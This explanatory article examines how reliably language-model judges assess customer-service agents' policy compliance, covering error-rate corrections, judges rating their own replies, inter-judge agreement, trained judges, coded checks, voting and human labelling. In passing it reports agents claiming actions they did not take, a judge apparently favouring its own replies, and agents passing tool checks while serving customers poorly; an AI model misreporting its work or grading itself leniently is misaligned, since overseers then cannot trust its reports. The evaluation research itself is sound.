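PPI++ is another way to combine human labels with a judge's verdicts. It takes the violation rate that people found in their sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rate on all replies and its flag rate on the sample. PPI++ sets the fraction to make the estimate as precise as possible, so the judge's verdicts have little effect on the estimate when they add little information.

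The Rogan–Gladen formula can also give an impossible, negative value for p if the judge flags fewer replies than its false-alarm rate predicts. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the automatic check on an agent that takes food and drink orders flagged none of 100 conversations, but human review found 23 defects. No formula can recover the true rate from zero flags. The judge behind the check could detect such problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, but the system that decided whether a conversation passed never used the judge's quality scores.

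The formula becomes unstable when d and f are close, because it then divides by a small number. It also fails when the error rates don't fit the data. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied a version of it to judges that compare pairs of answers, and 30 of the 35 corrected accuracies came out above 100%. The study kept the raw figures as its main results. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, uses a judge that flags too much, and reports corrected rates only to check how far its conclusions depend on the judge's errors. A company could likewise report the raw rate next to corrected rates for several plausible values of f.

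### When a model judges its own replies

In TOD-ProcBench's third task, six models wrote the next response for 3,310 partial conversations, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each response complied. It passed 95.3% of its own English responses. But in the benchmark's judging test, where half the responses were violations, it was right 76.1% of the time.

The shares of missed violations and false alarms added up to about 48% in that test, so d − f is about 0.52. Claude flagged 4.7% of its own replies, which gives

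p = (0.047 − f) / 0.52.

If Claude raised no false alarms, 9% of its replies violated the policy. This estimate falls as the false-alarm rate f rises, and reaches zero when f is 4.7%. On this calculation, between 91% and 100% of the replies complied, so the raw figure of 95% looks reasonable.

However, the calculation assumes that Claude made errors at the same rates in both tasks, which is unlikely. The compliant examples in the judging test were human replies, many of which merged steps, so Claude may well have rejected more than 4.7% of them. If it did, the formula gives a negative violation rate.

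The detection rate is an even bigger worry, because a model that skips an identity check after misreading the policy will probably misread it again when it judges the reply. If Claude caught only one in five of its own violations and raised no false alarms, 24% of its replies violated the policy.

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 95.3%, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not obviously favour its own replies over its predecessor's. That is only mildly reassuring, since two models from the same company may share misreadings.

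The low scores in this task are harder to interpret than the high ones. Gemma 3 27B scored 90% in English but only 30% to 33% in each of the other six languages, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 14% in English and 36% to 58% in the others. Many of the verdicts behind these scores come from the format problems that Ghazarian and colleagues report for some smaller models. Correcting for the judge's errors can't separate a reply in the wrong format from one that breaks the policy.

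### Five judges and the same conversations

The choice of judge can greatly change a score. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, an October 2026 study from Dialpad, 17 models played the support agent in the same 500 scenarios, and five judges graded every conversation as a whole. To pass, a conversation had to end in success or in a justified transfer or refusal, and score at least 4 out of 5 both for following the workflow and for respecting the limits on what the agent may do. It failed if the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, or if the agent didn't pass the fixed checks on its use of tools.

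These are the pass rates for five of the agents, with the judges ordered from strictest to most lenient:

| Agent | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.8% | 36.6% | 45.8% | 50.2% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26.8% | 28.8% | 37.0% | 45.2% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 25.6% | 35.2% | 43.0% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.0% | 22.6% | 25.8% | 28.2% | 35.6% |
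| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.6% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 27.4% | 31.2% |

A company that required a pass rate of 40% would accept GPT-5.4 with three of these judges and reject it with the other two. The pass mark of 4 exaggerates the difference between the judges. GPT-5.4's average score for following the workflow was 3.25 with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 4.03 with Gemma. These averages are less than one point apart, but one is below the pass mark and the other is above it.

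The rankings were much more stable. All five judges put the same four agents first, in the same order: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. The order varied more further down, where GPT-5 came fifth with two of the judges and seventh with GPT-5.5. There is also a hint that GPT-5 favoured itself. When the study added a larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, every judge except GPT-5 placed it above GPT-5.

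The study measures agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If two judges give the same verdict on a share a of conversations, and would do so on a share c by chance, then

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-5 passed about 15% of all the conversations and Gemma about 30%. If they had given verdicts at random at those rates, both would have passed 0.15 × 0.30 of the conversations and both would have failed 0.85 × 0.70, so they would have agreed on 64%. They actually agreed on 81.2%, which gives a kappa of about 0.48.

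Across the ten pairs of judges, raw agreement averaged 84.2% and kappa averaged 0.524, which the study calls moderate. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 agreed most (kappa 0.647), and GPT-5 and Qwen3.6 27B agreed least (0.412).

GPT-5 and Gemma disagreed on about 19% of conversations, and Gemma's pass rate was about 15 points higher, so in roughly nine out of ten disagreements Gemma passed the conversation and GPT-5 failed it. The two judges differ mostly in strictness, which helps explain why they rank the agents so similarly.

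People don't agree perfectly on such conversations either. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 of the food-ordering conversations for defects, without seeing the judge's verdicts. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but because defects were rare, chance alone would have produced 74% agreement, and kappa was 0.61. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but a kappa of 0.524 between judges seems less alarming given that two people reached only 0.61.

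Judges might agree more often on single messages than they did on whole conversations in Dialpad's study. Most messages raise no dispute, but one doubtful message can decide whether a conversation passes.

Agreement also doesn't show which judge is right. Dialpad's experts checked the written workflows but not the judges' verdicts, and the study acknowledges that a pass rate doesn't measure a judge's accuracy without human verdicts for comparison. As a result, d and f are unknown for all five judges, and there is no way to tell whether GPT-5.4's true pass rate is closer to 34% or 59%.

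## Ways to make the judge more reliable

The simplest way to get a better judge is to use a better model. GPT-4o missed 45% of the violations in CompliBench, and Gemini 3 Pro missed 6%. A company can also train a judge for the task, use ordinary code for exact checks, let several judges vote, or adjust the judge using replies that people have labelled.

### Training a judge for the task

Yang and colleagues trained a judge from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics card. They generated 1,400 training examples from the airline industry, gave GPT-5 the correct rules and labels, and had it write out the reasoning for each example. Qwen3-8B then learned to produce similar reasoning. Because GPT-5 didn't have to find the answers itself, the smaller model could learn to do better than GPT-5 does without that help.

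The table gives the share of conversations in which each judge named the right rule and gave the right verdict on every turn.

| Judge | Airlines | Healthcare | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 51.5% | 45.7% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5 | 47.3% | 28.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.1% | 57.1% | 51.3% |

The trained judge also caught 87% to 89% of violations, up from 26% to 32% before training, and beat GPT-5 in all three industries. But GPT-5 still scored three to six points higher on compliant turns, which matters when violations are rare. If 2% of an airline's replies break the policy, about one in seven of the trained judge's flags would be correct, compared with one in six for GPT-5. Both estimates assume the highest false-alarm rate that the scores allow.

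The airline result is the weakest evidence that the model learned a general skill, because the test conversations, though new, probably drew on the same pool of about 30 airline workflows as the training examples. The healthcare and insurance results are better evidence because the model had no training in those industries. It caught 88.7% of violations in healthcare, about the same as the 88.5% it caught in airlines, so it can't just have memorised airline rules.

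The trained judge could still have learned patterns left by the pipeline, which produced the conversations for all three industries. In the healthcare call about upload links, for example, the altered rule sent the links "exclusively" to the call channel. If altered rules often contain such odd restrictions, a judge could learn to spot them without consulting the policy. Giving the trained judge the wrong policy would test this, since its accuracy should fall sharply if it relies on the policy.

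Training also teaches a judge the test's conventions, such as which rule governs a goodbye. General-purpose models lack this training, which may explain some of the judge's lead over GPT-5. A company would want its judge to learn its own conventions, but Yang and colleagues did not test the judge on real calls. In *INSURE-Dial*, Gemini 2.5 Flash located 80% of the phases in generated calls and 73% in real ones. The models ranked in broadly the same order on both, so generated calls may be better for choosing a judge than for predicting its accuracy.

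The method needs no human labels, but generating the examples takes a working pipeline and many model calls. A company may not have to retrain the judge whenever a policy changes, because the judge is given the policy each time and worked for industries that weren't in its training data.

### Why general reward models did badly

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. Many use the same training formula as ComplianceScorer, in which only the difference between the two scores counts. Adding five to every score would leave the result unchanged, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. Yang and colleagues nevertheless used zero as the boundary for the four models that give a numerical score, counting a positive score as compliant and a negative one as a violation. These are two of the results in healthcare:

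| Reward model | Compliant turns accepted | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87% | 33% |
| internlm2-1.8b-reward | 14% | 96% |

The two models may be equally poor at telling compliant turns from violating ones, even though they look like opposites. If the scores for compliant and violating turns follow bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff for each model would make it right on about 64% of both kinds of turn.

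A misplaced boundary can't explain all the errors, because five other reward models that wrote out a verdict instead of a score also tended to favor one verdict. In healthcare, one of these models, glider, caught 74% of violations but accepted only 30% of compliant turns. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they were trained on preferences about single answers, which don't require following a long policy through a conversation. Model size isn't the main problem, since the Skywork model and the successful trained judge both have eight billion parameters.

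### Moving exact checks into code

A judge can misread a number or lose track of a completed step. Code that compares two numbers or looks up a log entry gives the same answer every time. The difficulty is deciding which rules code can handle.

*TellOnce*, a system for coding agents, has a sensible way of sorting them. *TellOnce* (2026) gives simple rules without exceptions to code and rules that need interpretation to a language model. If a rule is clear but no check for it proves reliable, the agent still receives the rule as guidance. The system sets ambiguous rules aside altogether. Applied to customer service, the sorting might look like this:

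| Policy rule | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The refund is $40 | Code compares the amount in the refund request |
| Two identifying details must match the account | Code counts the matches in the system's record |
| The agent must say that orders take up to 7 days | A model extracts the figure from the message, and code compares it |
| The customer must agree before a booking changes | A model reads the conversation |
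| The agent must show empathy | A model reads the message |
| Returned items must be "unused" | Nobody, until the company defines the word |

Many rules need both code and a model. In the phone-number case, the judge's job shrinks to one question about the message:

```
asks_for_number = judge("Does this message ask for the new phone number?")
verified = the log contains a successful identity check

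if asks_for_number and not verified:
    return "violation"
```

The judge no longer has to find the right step or track what has happened. But this works only if the retailer's system records successful identity checks. Where agents verify customers only by talking to them, the judge still has to read the conversation.

A language model can do much of the preparation. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model turns a customer-service policy into questions for a reviewer, along with code and a rule for when each action may go ahead. For flight cancellations, one question asks whether the customer booked within 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason. A booking system should hold the first three facts, so code could check them, leaving only the customer's reason for the reviewer to read. The instructions also give facts from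 tool results priority over the customer's account, which would prevent an agent from cancelling a flight just because a customer says she booked it that morning.

Once written, such checks take almost no time to run. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translated the policies in τ²-bench into Datalog, a language for logical rules. With 32 airline agents working at once, the median check took 0.19 milliseconds on the server, far less time than a language model takes to write a sentence.

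Code that sees only the agent's tool calls misses a lot of what happens in the conversation, including whether the customer consented. *PolicyGuard* (2026) compared such checks with a language model that read the whole conversation before each change to the company's records. The model caught a high share of violations while blocking about half as many calls as the code did. Coded checks showed a similar limit in Dialpad's *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, where Ministral-8B passed them in 86.8% of conversations but the five judges passed it in only 10.8% on average. The code checked whether the agent had called the required tools and ended the conversation, which an agent can do while handling the customer badly.

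Cresta had the reverse problem, a judge that missed what the record of tool calls would have revealed.

*INSURE-Dial* uses a model to record where each phase of a call occurs, whether the right person asked for the information, and whether the other person gave it. Fixed rules then use these records to determine compliance. If an insurer's representative says a plan is active before the agent asks, the phase meets the information requirement but not the procedural one. A company that wanted to allow this could change one line of the rules, rather than relying on a judge to interpret a new instruction consistently.

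When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the location of each phase, it reached the right overall verdict on procedure in 96% of the 50 real calls. When it had to find the phases itself, it located all of them in only 4% of calls. That 4% overstates the difficulty, because most phases counted as wrong if either end was off by a single turn. A judge that marks the identity check as starting one turn late can still recognize that the check took place.

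Code can also be wrong, and will then repeat its mistake in every conversation. In the IBM study of skipped checks, search code written by one model raised more false alarms than correct alarms. To catch such errors, *TellOnce* tests each check on generated examples that comply with the rule, break it, or fall outside it. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers, and a check that still fails after three rounds of revision is not used.

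### Several judges and a vote

Voting works well if judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose three judges are each wrong 8% of the time. A majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which would happen in

3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³ ≈ 1.8%

of cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three judges of about this quality: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges chose the better of two answers in 400 pairs, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, when independent errors would have given about 98%.

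The three models come from different companies but tend to fail on the same cases. If r is the average correlation between judges' errors, the number of independent judges that k judges are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For these three judges, r was 0.56, so their three votes were worth about 1.4 independent votes. The formula describes how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict the majority's accuracy.

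Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem of unreliable judgments. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, a task a little like comparing a reply with a rule. The nine models together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. On one set of sentences, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On another set, the majority was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best single judge.

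Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best judge, so a company would need labelled replies to do the same. People also disagreed about many of the sentences, so an error the models shared may be a defensible answer. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the accuracy of their majority vote to 69.2%.

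Running the same judge several times should help even less. Hossain and colleagues found that two copies of a judge that differed only in their random training seed made more similar errors than different models did. Repeated runs can average out chance variation in a verdict, but they won't help if the judge misreads the policy the same way each time. Dialpad's study suggests voting over repeated runs to reduce disagreement, but does not test it.

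Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues tested compliance verdicts, so the correlations may differ for those. A rough calculation can still show how much the correlations matter. The earlier airline example had 200 violations in 10,000 replies. Suppose the company adds a second, equally good judge and acts only when both flag a reply.

| Flagging rule | Violations caught, of 200 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
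|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 162 | 784 | 17% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 131 | 63 | 68% |
| Two judges, errors correlated at 0.56 | 148 | 467 | 24% |

Combining strong and weak models makes the votes more independent, but the weak models are also wrong more often. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the group went from being equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, slightly less often than that of the three frontier models alone. On a set of safety questions, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed group was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

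Each extra judge costs more, and a waiting customer has to wait for the slowest one. The best use of a second judge may be to find doubtful cases. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 91% of sentences when all nine models agreed and 63% when any of them disagreed. A company could send the disagreements to a person, but it would still miss the errors that all the judges share, which occurred in 9% of the unanimous cases.

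### Labels from the company's own conversations

A company needs human labels to know which judge is best, which checks to trust and where to set a threshold. Contact centres already produce some. According to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), evaluators typically review less than 5% of calls by hand against a standard list of questions.

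Labels from another business are a poor substitute for a company's own. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 retail and telecom conversations. The table shows the average human score divided by the judge's average score, across both judges and three versions of the agent.

| Measure | Telecom | Retail |
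|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of turns | 0.83–0.97 | 0.76–0.90 |
| User experience | 0.47–0.56 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 4.0–6.1 | 1.2–1.8 |

The judges rated user experience about twice as high as people did in both businesses, so a company could roughly halve the judges' scores. No single correction would work for safety, because the gap was far larger in telecom than in retail. These are ratios of average scores, so even with a ratio of 1, the judge and the human could disagree about individual conversations.

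Labelling each case took about 24 to 36 minutes, partly because the reviewers compared several versions of the conversation and traced speech-recognition errors. At 30 minutes each, 200 cases would take 100 hours. Checking single messages against a policy should be faster.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank used human labels to rewrite its judges' prompts. Three analysts labelled examples from real support conversations and explained each decision. The majority label counted as the correct answer. GPT-4.1 mini was the judge, and GPT-5.1 proposed changes to the prompt based on the judge's mistakes and the analysts' explanations. The researchers kept 30% of the examples for the final test.

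| What the judge checks | Labelled examples | Always giving the commoner answer | First prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Verification of customer input | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Use of card-delivery data | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The most convincing gain is on the card-delivery data, where the first prompt was hardly better than always giving the same answer. The revised prompt got about 37 more right than the first, out of about 245 test examples. The gain on customer input rests on only 27 test examples. The revised prompt got 24 of them right, compared with 21 for always giving the more common answer.

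Gupta and colleagues report that, on the card-reissue check, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same answer to every test example under the first prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the 78% score in the table, because identical answers would have scored about 50%.

The revised prompt also made different judges agree. On the reissue check, GPT-5 and o3 reached a kappa of 0.95, close to perfect agreement. Taking a vote among judges therefore helps less when the prompt is clear, but the judges may also agree on wrong answers. GPT-4.1 mini was still wrong on 18% of the examples.

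Labels can also show which questions to leave to people. In *ATOD* (2026), a test of conversational agents, one of the researchers reviewed 2,880 verdicts by a judge. The researcher agreed with 97% of the verdicts on whether one goal depended on another, but only 82% of those on whether an unprompted suggestion was helpful. A company with similar results could let the judge check prerequisites and have people decide whether suggestions are helpful.

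If the judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, labelled replies show what each score means. Suppose a share p of the replies with a given score are violations. Let m be the cost of missing a violation and c the cost of a needless review. Passing such a reply costs pm on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)c, so the company should flag it when

p > c / (c + m).

If failing to catch a skipped identity check costs the company 50 times as much as a needless review, the company should flag any reply with more than about a 2% chance of skipping the check. The threshold would be 50% for a slightly wordy reply, if failing to catch it costs the same as a needless review.

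When violations are rare, people have to read many replies to find the ones a judge missed. In the airline example, the judge passed 9,054 replies, of which 38 were violations, so someone would have to read about 2,400 passed replies to find ten violations. Labelling flagged replies is quicker, but it reveals only false alarms. A company can estimate the detection rate by planting known violations in its own conversations, as CompliBench does, but planted violations may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. The company should therefore also have people read a random sample of passed replies, including some on which every judge agreed.
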